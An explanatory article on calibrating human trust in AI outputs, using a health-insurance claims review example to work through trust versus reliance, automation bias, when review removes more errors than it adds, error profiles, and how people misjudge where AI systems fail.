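# Calibrated trust in AI outputs: overseeing systems that are usually right and err in unfamiliar ways

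## What it means to trust an AI output to the right degree

Calibrated trust in an AI system is trust that matches how reliable the system is. The idea comes from human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines. In 1987 Bonnie Muir proposed a model for matching people's trust in computerised decision aids to how the aids perform (described in Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023, *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*). The same problem now arises whenever a human reviewer checks an AI system's answer, draft or recommendation before it takes effect. Such systems are usually right, but their mistakes often come where a human expert would not make them, so the reviewer's ordinary sense of where mistakes happen is a poor guide.

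Suppose a health insurer uses an AI system to draft decisions on claims. An assessor compares each draft with the claim file and either approves or changes it. In one month she reviews 1,000 drafts, of which 950 are right. Of the 50 wrong drafts, 30 are among the 100 claims where the patient is also covered by a second insurer, because the system confuses which policy pays first, a question experienced assessors find routine. The other 20 are spread across the remaining 900 claims. The assessor doesn't know how many drafts are wrong or where the errors are concentrated. She has only seen a long run of drafts she agreed with, and she has to decide how carefully to check the next one.

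### Trust and reliance

An assessor's opinion of the system is different from what she does with its draft. In *Trust in Automation*, a review that much later work builds on, Lee and See (2004) define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach her goals when the situation is uncertain and she stands to lose something. Reliance is behaviour, which here means accepting, changing or rejecting an output. Lee and See relate the two using a model from social psychology in which beliefs lead to attitudes, then intentions, then actions. Workload, shortage of time, the effort of doing otherwise and a person's confidence in her own skill can all affect whether she acts on her attitude. For example, an assessor with sixty claims left and an hour to go may accept drafts she doubts.

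People's answers to questionnaires only partly predict how they will behave. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who said they were more inclined to rely on an AI system also followed its advice more often, with a correlation of 0.43, which accounts for about 18% of the variation. Within each of the three versions of the system, however, the correlation was negative, though in one version it was too weak to rule out chance. The positive overall correlation therefore seems to come more from differences between the versions than from differences between people.

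People can also rely heavily on a system they don't trust much. Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, interviewed graduate students who thought AI systems were unreliable but used them constantly, because the systems are available at two in the morning and do not judge. One student admitted, "I use it way more than I probably should." With eight students, the study can show that this combination exists, but not how common it is. Similarly, participants in a laboratory study by Skitka, in *Automation*, a report for NASA, estimated that a monitoring aid was about 82% reliable when it was 94% reliable, yet still followed roughly four of its six wrong instructions. Asking reviewers whether they trust a system is therefore a weak test of how they use it, and *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022), on explainable AI, warns researchers against inferring use from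 stated trust.

The literature does not separate these terms so neatly. Mehrotra and colleagues found "appropriate trust", "calibrated trust" and "appropriate reliance" used as near-synonyms, and one definition they collected equates appropriate trust with the accuracy of people's final decisions, a measure of behaviour. The terms for errors in reliance are more consistent. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) uses "overreliance" for accepting wrong advice and "underreliance" for rejecting right advice.

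### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Calibration is one of three properties Lee and See use to describe well-placed trust. It is the match between a person's trust and what the automation can do. Overtrust is trust above that level, and distrust is trust below it. If the assessor correctly believes the system gets 95 drafts in 100 right, her trust is perfectly calibrated for the month as a whole.

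It is also wrong for almost every claim she opens. The system is right 70% of the time on claims with a second insurer and nearly 98% of the time on the rest. Her trust lacks resolution, which is how much trust changes when capability changes. Resolution is poor when large differences in capability produce only small differences in trust. It would still be poor if, say, she were 93% sure instead of 95% on claims with a second insurer, where the system's accuracy is almost thirty points lower.

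Specificity describes how narrowly trust applies, both by function and over time. Functional specificity means trusting each function of a system separately. The claims system might read amounts off invoices almost without fault but apply the rules on order of payment badly. An assessor with high functional specificity would accept the amounts and check how the rules were applied. Temporal specificity means adjusting trust as the system's capability changes from moment to moment. If the vendor replaces the underlying model in March, or the insurer starts selling a kind of policy the system has never processed, the record up to February becomes much weaker evidence of how well the system will perform. Someone with low temporal specificity adjusts only to long-run change, and so would trust the system as much in April as in February.

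All three properties compare trust with actual performance, so somebody has to know what that performance is. Benk and Sokol (2026) argue in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* that calibration presupposes a known right answer and a fixed standard, and that many decisions for which people now consult AI have neither. The user may not yet know what she wants, and the AI may change her mind about it. Benk and Sokol do accept calibration for decisions with a clear scope. An insurance claim is mostly of that sort, since it can be checked against a contract, but advice on whether to change careers is not. The review calculations further on also require someone who can establish, at least afterwards, which outputs were wrong.

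### Misuse, disuse and automation bias

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley named two failures of reliance, and human-factors researchers still use their terms. Misuse is overreliance on automation, which can lead to failures of monitoring or biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect or underuse of automation, and false alarms are a common cause. If designers set an alarm without considering how rare the danger is, most of its alarms will be false and operators will start to ignore it. Parasuraman and Riley used a third term, abuse, for when designers and managers automate whatever they can and leave the operator with the remainder. A job reviewing AI outputs, created because somebody ought to look at them, may well fit that description.

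Lee and See give cases of both failures. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when the automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours. Operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers and lost much of their benefit. Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues (2001), in *A Framework of Automation Use*, define misuse and disuse by what a rational decision maker would do. Misuse is relying on an aid when ignoring it would serve the person better, and disuse is ignoring it when relying on it would. In experiments they describe, even among participants who had learned that an aid was far more accurate than they were, 81% chose to have their reward depend on their own decisions. By the rational standard, accepting a single error does not show that the assessor misused the aid, because she may have been right not to spend half an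 hour checking a draft that was very probably sound.

Automation bias is narrower than misuse and concerns how a person reaches a decision. Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, who coined the term in 1996, meant the use of automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and ...". Skitka distinguishes two kinds of resulting error. A commission error happens when someone follows an automated directive without verifying it, or despite other information that contradicts it. For example, the assessor follows the draft's recommendation to pay in full, even though the policy in the file contradicts it. An omission error happens when someone misses a problem because the automation did not detect it. If the system also flags suspicious invoices, an assessor who passes a forged one because no flag appeared has made an omission error. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*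 reports that both kinds occur among experts as well as novices. It treats automation bias as closely related to complacency, the habit of checking a system less than its failures warrant.

### When review removes more errors than it adds

An output is right or wrong, and the reviewer accepts or changes it, so there are four possible outcomes. The table shows the number of claims with each outcome in the claims example, assuming the assessor corrects 40% of the wrong drafts and wrongly changes 3% of the right ones. Some numbers include half a claim because they are averages over many months.

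| | Reviewer accepts the output | Reviewer changes the output |
|---|---|---|
| AI right (950) | Right answer stands: 921.5 | New error, by underreliance: 28.5 |
| AI wrong (50) | Error stands, by overreliance: 30 | Error corrected: 20 |

Without any review, 50 of the insurer's 1,000 decisions would have been wrong. The reviewer caught two in five of those errors, missing 30, and left 97% of the good drafts alone. But she introduced about 28 errors by changing the other good drafts, so about 58 decisions were wrong after her review.

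The general condition takes a few lines. Let *e* be the AI's error rate, *c* the catch rate (the share of wrong outputs that reviewers correct) and *f* the false override rate (the share of right outputs that they wrongly change). A wrong output that the reviewer changes into a different wrong answer counts as not caught. Review removes *c·e* errors per output and adds *f·(1 − e)*. It lowers the number of errors only if

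*c·e > f·(1 − e)*

Solving for *f* gives the break-even false override rate, *c·e/(1 − e)*. With *c* at 40% and *e* at 5%, it is about 2.1%, so the assessor's 3% is above break-even. Equivalently, the catch rate has to be more than *(1 − e)/e* times the false override rate. For a system that is right 95 times in 100, that means more than 19 times, and hers is about 13 times. Even someone who caught every error would do net harm by changing more than 5.3% of the correct drafts.

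As the AI improves, a reviewer must be more accurate to do more good than harm. At an error rate of 1%, the reviewer's catch rate must be at least 99 times the false override rate, so a reviewer who catches 40% of errors can spoil at most four right outputs in a thousand. A review that helped with last year's system can therefore do harm with this year's, even if the reviewer works the same way. The limit also differs between kinds of case. With a 40% catch rate, the highest acceptable false override rate is 17% on the 100 double-cover claims and 0.9% on the other 900. An assessor whose false override rate falls between these two limits helps on the first group and does harm on the second, so resolution and specificity matter in practice even when the average looks fine.

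Experiments have measured both rates. In one, reported by Dzindolet and colleagues, students used an automated detector to help them judge whether a photograph of terrain contained a camouflaged soldier. The students erred 27% of the time when the detector was wrong and 13% of the time when it was right, which gives a catch rate of 73%, far better than the assessor's, and a false override rate of 13%. If those averages held whatever the detector's accuracy, the students would have been more accurate than a detector that was right 75% of the time, but less accurate than one that was right 90% of the time. They would have matched a detector that was right about 85% of the time.

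Evidence from outside the laboratory is mixed. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) argues that people are bad at telling good algorithmic outputs from bad ones, so they discount accurate recommendations and follow inaccurate ones. It cites the London police, who judged a live facial recognition system's matches correct at three times the true rate. By contrast, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) examined call workers at a child-welfare service whose risk-scoring tool had displayed some miscalculated scores. The workers were more likely to override the tool when the score was badly off, which is the pattern the inequality requires, because they drew on other information from the call or the records. It probably mattered that this information did not come from the algorithm.

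If some errors do more harm than others, each side of the inequality needs a weight. The assessor removes 20 errors and adds 28.5, so her review is worthwhile if a removed error is at least 1.4 times as harmful as an added one. That could easily hold if she mostly corrects wrongful refusals to patients and her own errors are small overpayments. The required ratio can be much higher. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study that used AI models instead of people as overseers, found that showing the overseer a detailed record of how an answer was produced cut missed errors from 1.4% to zero but raised false alarms from 39% to 60%. With equal numbers of sound and flawed items, the benefit offsets the harm only if a missed error is at least about fifteen times as harmful as a false alarm.

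Checking also takes up the reviewer's time. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) treats checking as a search in which the chance of finding an error, if there is one, grows with the minutes spent. In its worked example, an error takes five minutes to find on average, ten minutes to repair, and ten hours to undo if the reviewer misses it. Checking then saves time overall only if the system errs in more than about 0.85% of drafts. At the claims system's 5%, the best checking time is about nine minutes per draft, which is enough to catch 83% of the errors. A reviewer who believed that the system erred once in 200 drafts, rather than the true once in 20, would not check at all. She would save nine minutes of checking on each draft, but undoing the errors she missed would raise the total work by an average of about sixteen minutes per draft.

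Lijo concludes that it is better to trust a system too little than too much, because where errors are frequent enough, trusting it ten times too much causes nearly five times the loss of trusting it ten times too little. But his model assumes that checking never makes a correct draft wrong. Suspicion leads people to override correct outputs, so the real asymmetry is likely to be smaller.

### Better than the AI, or no worse than the person

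The inequality expresses one standard of success, that the reviewer and the AI together should do better than the AI alone. The other standard is that they should do no worse than the reviewer would have done unaided. If the assessor would have decided 100 of the 1,000 claims wrongly without the AI, her 58 errors with it meet the second standard but not the first.

The standard depends on what the organisation would otherwise do. An insurer that has always had people decide claims, and is legally required to keep a person responsible, can reasonably ask whether the new arrangement is at least as good as the old one. If an insurer would otherwise send out the AI's drafts unchecked, it has to ask whether the assessors it pays to make them safer are doing so.

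*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) distinguishes human augmentation, where a person and AI together outperform the person alone, from synergy, also known as complementarity, where they outperform both the person alone and the AI alone. The newest pooled evidence is that augmentation is common and synergy is not. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers on generative AI. On average, people with AI outperformed people without it by about half a standard deviation (0.53), but fell short of the better of the person or the AI alone by about a third of a standard deviation (0.35). The studies cover many kinds of joint work besides review, and their results vary widely, so neither average predicts how a given review will turn out.

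Only 171 of those 1,955 comparisons included the AI working alone. The rest cannot show whether the person made the AI's work better or worse. An insurer cannot tell either if it has compared its assessors with and without the system but never scored the system's drafts before the assessors worked on them.

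## Find out where the AI errs, not only how often

If an AI system is 95% accurate, an assessor can expect about 50 wrong drafts in every 1,000, but she can't tell from that figure which drafts to check. Suppose two claims systems each make 50 errors in 1,000 drafts, and she has time to check 100. In the first system, 45 of the errors fall among 100 claims that she can recognise from the file, such as claims for treatment abroad. If she checks those 100 and spots every error, she catches 45. The second system's errors are spread evenly across all 1,000 drafts, so any 100 she picks will contain about five, and she would have to check about 900 to catch 45.

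After her review, 5 errors remain in the first system's drafts and 45 in the second's. A less accurate system that made 70 errors, 65 of them among the recognisable claims, would also leave only 5, fewer than the second system. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) argue for this reason in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* that predictable failure matters more than a high average. Unpredictable failure forces an organisation either to review everything, which uses up most of the time the AI saved, or to accept a risk it cannot see.

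The assessor gains only if she can recognise the risky claims before she knows the right answer. If the file marks them imperfectly, and only 60 of her 100 checks are of risky claims, she catches about 27 errors. She needs an error profile, which is a description of the kinds of case in which the system errs.

### Gans's model of jagged intelligence

The computer scientist Andrej Karpathy used the term "jagged intelligence" for uneven performance, where a system does well on one task and fails on another that looks much the same. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, Gans (2026) treats this as an information problem. Users care how reliable the system is on the task in front of them, but they usually see only its average quality.

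In the model, every task is a point on a line, with similar tasks close together. The right answer wanders along the line at random (as a Brownian motion), so the answers to two tasks tend to differ more the further apart the tasks lie. The AI has the right answer at scattered points. For a task between two of them, it draws a straight line from one known answer to the next. At a distance *d* into a gap of length *X*, its expected squared error is

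*d(X − d)/X*

This is zero at both ends of the gap and largest in the middle, and it averages *X*/6. The user doesn't know where the known points are, so she can't tell whether her task is next to one of them or in the middle of a long gap.

She is also more likely to be in a long gap than the average gap length suggests, because long gaps contain more tasks. Gans compares the AI's knowledge to a bridge whose spans alternate between 2 and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but the long spans make up 80% of the bridge, so the span a person is on at any point averages 6.8 metres. Someone who considers spans of up to 6 metres safe would cross if she knew only the 5-metre average, but she should refuse because the 6.8-metre average exceeds her limit.

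The same logic applies to adoption. If the known points lie at random with density *λ*, the average gap is 1/*λ*, but the gap containing a task averages 2/*λ*. The expected error on a task is then 1/(3*λ*). A user who must use the system for every task or not at all benefits only if she can tolerate an error of that size, and she can tolerate less when stakes are high or checking is difficult.

A user who can see the expected error on each task does better than one who can't. She relies on the AI where the error is tolerable and avoids it elsewhere, so she always benefits from having it. By Gans's formula, when the uninformed user gains nothing on average, the informed user still gets about a third of the benefit of a faultless system. Her advantage shrinks as the system improves, because she has fewer tasks to avoid.

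Doubling the number of known points shortens the bridge's spans to 1 and 4 metres. Every task becomes at least as safe as before, but the walker still spends 80% of the way on the longer spans. Gans uses this to explain why surprising failures persist while benchmark scores rise. The result depends on new knowledge being added at random points. If developers could space the same number of points evenly, the expected error would halve, which is a reason to aim new training data at known weak spots. Gans does not test the model on data, and real tasks differ in more than one dimension. Still, the model shows that an accurate average can mislead a user, and that knowing where a system errs can make it worth using even when its average is too low.

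### Where the unevenness may come from

Gans takes the gaps as given. Tsiokos (2026), in *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, looked for a cause by training small neural networks on a game in which every right answer can be computed. Each round shows four records, and each record puts a weight in one of five slots. A high total in the first slot switches a hidden mode on, a low total switches it off, and a middling total leaves it unchanged. The mode sets the odds for the next round. To predict those odds, a network needs the first slot's total and a memory of the mode, but Tsiokos trained the networks only on the prediction.

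The networks learned the part of the arithmetic they needed for the prediction. A simple classifier could read the first slot's total from a network's internal state 97–98% of the time, but it could read the other four slots' totals only 5–10% of the time, less often than before training. The networks' average prediction error was tiny, yet they did worse than a predictor with no memory on some specially constructed sequences.

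In a later batch, three networks together misread 473 boards. In 433 of those, the first-slot total was at or next to a cutoff between low, middling and high. Less than 4% of all boards have such a total, so a reviewer who knew about the cutoffs could have found nine out of ten errors by checking one board in 26.

Tsiokos concludes that a network trained on a final answer learns the intermediate steps unevenly, may fail to use a step it has learned, and may lose it in further training. Experiments that changed one thing at a time support parts of this. When Tsiokos fed a network's own computed totals into its prediction, misreadings fell by a factor of 1.3 to 17. A single further training update on the prediction alone damaged an exact calculation of the totals. Some failures remained even when the networks received exact totals, and Tsiokos could not explain 19 of the 42 failing sequences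 examined in detail. The networks had about 40,000 parameters and played one game, so it is an open question whether large language models become uneven in the same way.

Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) propose a different explanation in *Cognitive Dark Matter*, that AI is unreliable at skills that leave few traces in text, such as monitoring one's own work. They asked leading models for a web app for practising chess endgames. The models wrote competent code for a board with draggable pieces, but most often filled it with illegal positions, which a chess library already in the program could have detected. A novice programmer might have struggled to build the board but would have checked that the app could be used for practice.

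These explanations suggest different places to look for errors in the claims system. Gans's model suggests checking rare kinds of claim, and Tsiokos's experiment suggests checking claims just above or below a policy limit. Mineault and colleagues' explanation suggests checking claims where an assessor would notice that her own result made no sense and start again. These are guesses to test on the system's output.

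### Error consistency

If an AI system erred where people err, an experienced assessor's sense of difficulty could serve as its error profile. Error consistency measures how far two decision makers are right and wrong on the same cases. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy* (an earlier paper than the 2026 study of that name), start with the observed agreement *A*, the share of cases on which both are right or both are wrong. Two accurate decision makers will agree on most cases by chance. If their accuracies are *p₁* and *p₂* and their errors are unrelated, the expected agreement is

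*E = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)*

Error consistency is the agreement beyond chance, as a share of the most there could be:

*κ = (A − E)/(1 − E)*

Zero means no more overlap than chance would produce, and 1 means that the two err on exactly the same cases.

If a claims system is right on 95% of claims and an assessor working alone is right on 90%, they would agree on 86% of claims by chance (0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.86). Agreement of 86% may therefore sound high, but it is no evidence that they tend to err on the same claims. Over 1,000 claims, the system makes 50 errors and the assessor 100, and by chance they would share five. If they share 20, both are wrong on 20 claims and both are right on 870. Observed agreement is then 0.89, and *κ* is (0.89 − 0.86)/(1 − 0.86), or about 0.21. This pair could not reach a *κ* of 1, because their accuracies differ. If the assessor also made all 50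 of the system's errors, *κ* would be 0.64.

Geirhos and colleagues compared the errors of people and image-recognition networks using *κ*, which measures how much two observers agree, beyond chance, in which images they get right and wrong. In one experiment, the pictures combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. The average *κ* was 0.33 between two people and 0.07 between a person and a standard network. It reached 0.71 between two networks of quite different design. More accurate networks did not err more like people, except on silhouettes.

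Language models sometimes make mistakes like people's. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) found that models and people made similar mistakes on the same everyday reasoning questions, including pairs of questions that differ by one word. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) found that they made similar categories of error on matched reasoning tasks. It therefore makes sense to measure, for each kind of work, whether an AI's errors are unfamiliar to its reviewers.

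### Easy cases and current models

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested whether a reviewer short of time could safely skip the easy cases with the models of the day. They gave 32 models from three families (GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM) additions, anagrams, questions about cities, science questions and text-editing tasks, wording each item 15 different ways. They rated each item's difficulty from 0 to 100 by how often people expected an average person to fail it.

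The models did worse on items that people considered harder, so human difficulty was a useful guide to where they would err. But they also failed on easy items. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard items, and no LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy on the easiest ones. The main exception was science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect on items up to medium difficulty. Newer models also declined to answer much less often and gave plausible wrong answers instead, so reviewers lost a possible warning sign.

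The study did not include models that reason at length before answering or use outside tools. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues later collected examples of the same problems in early reasoning models such as o1-preview, but these examples don't show how often the problems occurred.

The best models of late 2026 have far fewer such failures. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 elementary tasks, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The tasks came in 136 groups of four close variants. The top five models got 96–98% right on a single attempt. People got 91% right, working without tools on one task from each group.

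Kelly and colleagues exposed the remaining errors by having each model attempt each of a group's four variants four times. When a model had to be right on every attempt to pass a group, the top five passed an average of 85.8% of the groups. Each of them had solved at least one variant in every group, so they seldom lacked the ability altogether. Among the top 12 models, most groups with any failure had failures on only one variant. In one group, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant.

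Across all 18 models, 73% of wrong answers came from misperceiving a picture. The best model passed 98% of the groups in mathematics and symbol manipulation but 90% of those in vision. People tended to do worse on the types of task where the models did better, with a correlation of −0.64 between human and model accuracy across 19 types. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right.

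Kelly and colleagues kept only tasks that at least one earlier model had failed, so their figures don't show how often models fail on everyday requests. For the strongest models, easy text problems with clear rules are now close to the safe region that Zhou and colleagues looked for, but easy questions about pictures are not. Reviewing a claims file full of scanned invoices involves many such picture questions.

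### How to build an error profile

An error profile starts with a sample of outputs for which someone has independently established the right answers. The insurer divides the sample by type of case and computes an error rate for each type. It must use types it can recognize before it knows the right answer, such as "double cover", rather than types like "claims the system misunderstood".

A random sample is an inefficient way to find where the AI errs. In the claims system introduced earlier, 200 random drafts would include only about 20 double-cover claims, with about six errors among them. Drawing 100 drafts from each suspect type of claim is better. Even if those 100 contain no errors, the true error rate for that type could still be as high as about 3%. And if the team tries forty ways of dividing the claims, about two will look unusual by chance, so it should confirm any apparent weak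 spot on new cases.

Dividing by type misses any type that nobody thought of. Another AI model could read the errors and sort them into kinds, but it may not sort them as people would. In *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026), two people who sorted language models' reasoning failures agreed with a *κ* (a measure of agreement) of 0.66, while AI judges agreed with those people at less than 0.1. Agreement between AI models does not show that they are right, either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that on one large set of benchmark results, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. A second model may therefore confirm an error that a person would have caught.

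The next step is to grade the same cases by human difficulty. Before seeing any drafts, experienced assessors estimate how likely a competent colleague would be to get each claim wrong. Plotting the system's error rate against these grades shows whether it errs on claims that assessors find routine. The grades need to come from people who do the work, whereas most participants in Zhou and colleagues' study were not experts. A single scale of difficulty can also hide a weakness. In Kelly and colleagues' test, the models did no better on tasks that all four human testers had solved than on tasks that one of the four had missed (89% against 93%).

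The insurer should then vary the wording and format of each case without changing the right decision. It can submit one claim as a typed form and as a scanned letter, reorder the lines of an invoice or change the patient's name. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a model that fails on "Add 3913 and 92" but succeeds on "3913 + 92 =". The insurer should also run each version several times, because some errors appear only on some attempts. Kelly and colleagues found that roughly half of the shortfall came from tasks that a model failed on every attempt and the rest from tasks it failed only sometimes.

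Measuring only variation misses the first kind. A system that always applies the wrong order of payment will look stable, so each version still needs checking against the right answer. The profile should also include the system's settings. When Kelly and colleagues lowered the reasoning effort of one model, Gemini 4 Carbon, the share of groups it passed fell from 97.5% to 55.1% in mathematics and symbol manipulation but only from 69.9% to 66.8% in vision. An insurer that switches to a cheaper setting may therefore face new weak spots.

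To compare the system's errors with human ones, assessors decide the same claims without seeing the system's drafts, and the insurer computes *κ* for the whole sample and for each type of claim. A low *κ* is a sign that assessors' own experience will not help them find the system's errors. It also means that the insurer might benefit from dividing the work between assessors and the system, which a later section discusses, because they make different errors.

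The measure needs many cases. In a sample of 200 claims, the system would make about 10 errors and the assessors 20, with one shared by chance. A second shared error would raise *κ* from 0 to 0.07, the value that Geirhos and colleagues found between people and networks. The measure also ignores how serious an error is and which wrong answer each side gave.

All of these steps describe cases like the ones already tested. Prunty and colleagues try to predict performance on new tasks by matching what a task demands to what a system can do. They compare this to knowing that a high jumper can clear two metres, which predicts her next jump better than knowing she has cleared 85% of her attempts.

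Two AI models rated about 19,500 benchmark questions from 0 to 5 on how much they required abilities such as memory, planning and social understanding. A statistical model then used the questions that six AI systems got right and wrong to estimate each system's level in eight groups of abilities. Separately, 410 employees chose the five abilities that mattered most for each of their main work activities and divided 100 points among those five.

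All six systems were strongest in factual knowledge, language and social understanding. They were weakest in planning, reasoning about how to use objects and tools, and keeping track of objects out of view. Combining these profiles with the employees' points gave each system a suitability score for 18 work activities. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked first on all 18, because employees valued much the same abilities for every activity. The current method is therefore better for choosing between systems than for finding where one will fail.

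This is partly because the employees rated how important each ability was, not how much of it the work required. Planning may be vital to a task that needs only a little of it. The benchmark questions were also mostly text, and Prunty and colleagues tested the models without the tools and memory that agents use. For the claims system, such a profile can suggest which claims to sample next, for example those that require tracking several treatments over a year. The insurer still has to check those drafts to learn whether the system gets them wrong.

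## Learn what reviewers expect the AI to get wrong, and correct it

An error profile is useful only if it changes which drafts the assessor checks, and she already has her own idea of where the system is weak. That idea comes partly from the drafts she has seen, but much of it comes from years of working with people. If a new colleague correctly settles a disputed claim for heart surgery, she will assume, usually rightly, that he can also settle a routine dental claim.

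If she makes the same assumption about the claims system, she will skip the double-cover claims, which experienced assessors find routine but the system gets wrong 30% of the time. Whoever sets up the review needs to know where such assumptions come from and why months of using the system may not correct them.

### Judging an AI by what people find hard

Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, call this assumption "human projection". In their model, people judge each other as if everyone had a single level of ability in a field and every task had a level of difficulty, so that the chance of success rises with ability and falls with difficulty. School tests rest on similar assumptions. How much a result reveals about ability then depends on the difficulty of the task. Nearly everyone can add 12 and 15, so a right answer is weak evidence of ability, but a wrong one is strong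 evidence of low ability. A right answer to a problem that most people fail is strong evidence of high ability.

The trouble starts when people apply this reasoning to an AI and use the wrong scale of difficulty. If *h* is how hard a task is for people and *a* is how hard it is for the AI, the person acts as if its difficulty for the AI were

*λh + (1 − λ)a*

*λ* is the degree of projection, from 0 to 1. At 0 the reviewer judges a task by how hard it is for the AI, and at 1 entirely by how hard it is for people. A reviewer with a high *λ* can reason correctly from each result and still be wrong about the AI, because she has misjudged which tasks are harder for it.

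Dreyfuss and Raux tested the model with 414 multiple-choice maths problems from international school tests. They measured each problem's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5 solved 82% of the problems and failed about a fifth at every level of difficulty. The researchers then asked 911 people to estimate the chance that ChatGPT had solved particular problems, and 222 others to estimate the same chance for a randomly chosen person.

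On average, people gave ChatGPT an 80% chance of answering correctly, which was almost exactly right. But they gave it about 90% on the easiest problems and 65% on the hardest, although its accuracy was the same on both. Reviewers with these beliefs would check too few answers to easy problems and too many answers to hard ones, and asking them about the system's overall accuracy would not reveal the mistake.

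Participants next saw ChatGPT's answer to another problem, marked right or wrong, and could revise an earlier estimate. After a right answer, they raised it more if the problem was hard than if it was easy, with a difference of about 13 percentage points between very hard and very easy problems. After a wrong answer, they lowered it more if the problem was easy, though this effect was smaller.

ChatGPT 3.5 is long out of date, and its similar accuracy on easy and hard problems does not hold for all language models. Zhou and colleagues found that language models did worse on items that people considered harder. Dreyfuss and Raux do not call projection a bias, because human difficulty is a sensible basis for a first guess when someone knows nothing else about the AI. The experiment shows that people use it even where it leads them to the wrong answer. Three more years of using AI may have changed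 how much they rely on it.

### Why experience may not correct the belief

Dreyfuss and Raux ran a second experiment in which participants who started with the wrong guess could learn from results. Participants chose whether to give each of 60 maths problems to a person or an AI, then found out whether the one they chose had solved it. Half the problems were easy and half were hard. People solved the easy ones 78% of the time and the hard ones 23% of the time, while the AI solved 66% of each.

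The best policy was to give the easy problems to people and the hard ones to the AI. With ten problems of each kind, this yields 14.4 right answers on average, compared with 13.2 for the AI alone and 10.1 for people alone. Dreyfuss and Raux prove that someone who projects fully will never settle on this policy.

Suppose she does start by giving the AI only the hard problems. She sees it beat people on those, concludes that it is more able, and infers that it must beat people on the easy problems too, so she gives it everything. She then sees it solve 66% of the easy problems, fewer than people do. This should change her mind, but she treats the difficulty of the problems as known, so she can revise only her estimate of the AI's ability.

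With the simplest curve used in school testing, the ability that best fits a 66% success rate on both easy and hard problems implies rates of about 90% on the easy ones and 42% on the hard ones. Both are above the human rates, so she keeps giving every problem to the AI and attributes its failures on easy problems to bad luck. A person who starts out too pessimistic can also get stuck, because if she never uses the AI, she never sees evidence against her belief.

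Real participants did better than this. Dreyfuss and Raux presented the AI to some of them as "Morgan", with a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing, and to others as a black box. After the 60 problems, 34% of the Morgan group gave everything to the AI and 55% chose the best policy. In the black-box group, 15% gave everything to the AI and 73% chose the best policy. Human-like presentation therefore seems to encourage projection, though each group had fewer than 60 people. In an earlier, larger sample, the black-box group also over-used the AI less but was no more likely to choose the best policy, possibly because participants had misjudged which problems were harder for people.

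More than half of the participants found the best policy even with Morgan, but unlike an assessor, they saw two clearly labelled kinds of problem and immediately learned whether each answer was right.

### Strange mistakes and a parenting chatbot

People also judge an AI by whether they can imagine a person making its mistake. Dreyfuss and Raux studied this with Dewey, a chatbot on a parenting website. Dewey matched each question to a stored one and displayed an answer that the site's staff had approved, so it typically failed by giving sound advice about something else. If a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, advice on where to install the seat is as useless as advice on the best brand of baby food, but it is much easier to imagine a person making the first mistake.

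The researchers found five pairs of real failures like these. In each pair, the users had asked the same thing, and other parents had rated the two answers equally useless but considered one misunderstanding much more reasonable. Then 905 parents and expectant parents each read three good answers and two failures. Those who saw the stranger failures lowered their estimate of Dewey's accuracy by 80% more than those who saw the reasonable ones. Afterwards, 39% of the people who saw the stranger failures chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of the other group. In the next three weeks, 1.3% of the first group used Dewey, compared with 3.3% of the second. The evidence on later use is weak because those percentages represent only about 6 and 15 people.

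Most of Dewey's answers were useful, and Dreyfuss and Raux argue that a strange mistake was much weaker evidence against it than it would be against a person. One absurd draft could lead an assessor to distrust the system on claims it handles well. The greater danger may be that she trusts it too much. If a draft applies the wrong order of payment, she may not notice, or she may take the error for an ordinary slip and not be suspicious of the next draft.

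### How far people generalise from one answer

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied these inferences in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* They define a "human generalization function", which describes how people who have seen an AI answer one question judge whether it will get another right. In their survey, participants estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly, then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The survey collected 18,972 pairs of estimates on 79 tasks, from law to tracking which footballers had swapped positions.

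For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimates. Seeing a model answer a question about a television sitcom, for instance, did not affect what they expected of its arithmetic. The researchers therefore used early responses to find pairs that would change people's minds. A small language model trained on the responses could predict fairly well which pairs would, so people generalise in regular ways. It also predicted more changes of mind after wrong answers than after right ones (46% against 32%).

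These habits can make a better model less useful. Vafa and colleagues give the example of two models that answer every arithmetic question correctly. The first can do nothing else, and a user who sees this asks it only arithmetic questions, so it is always right. The second can also do multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which students learn first. The user decides that this model is good at mathematics in general and uses it for all three subjects. If she asks the same number of questions in each, it is wrong a third of the time.

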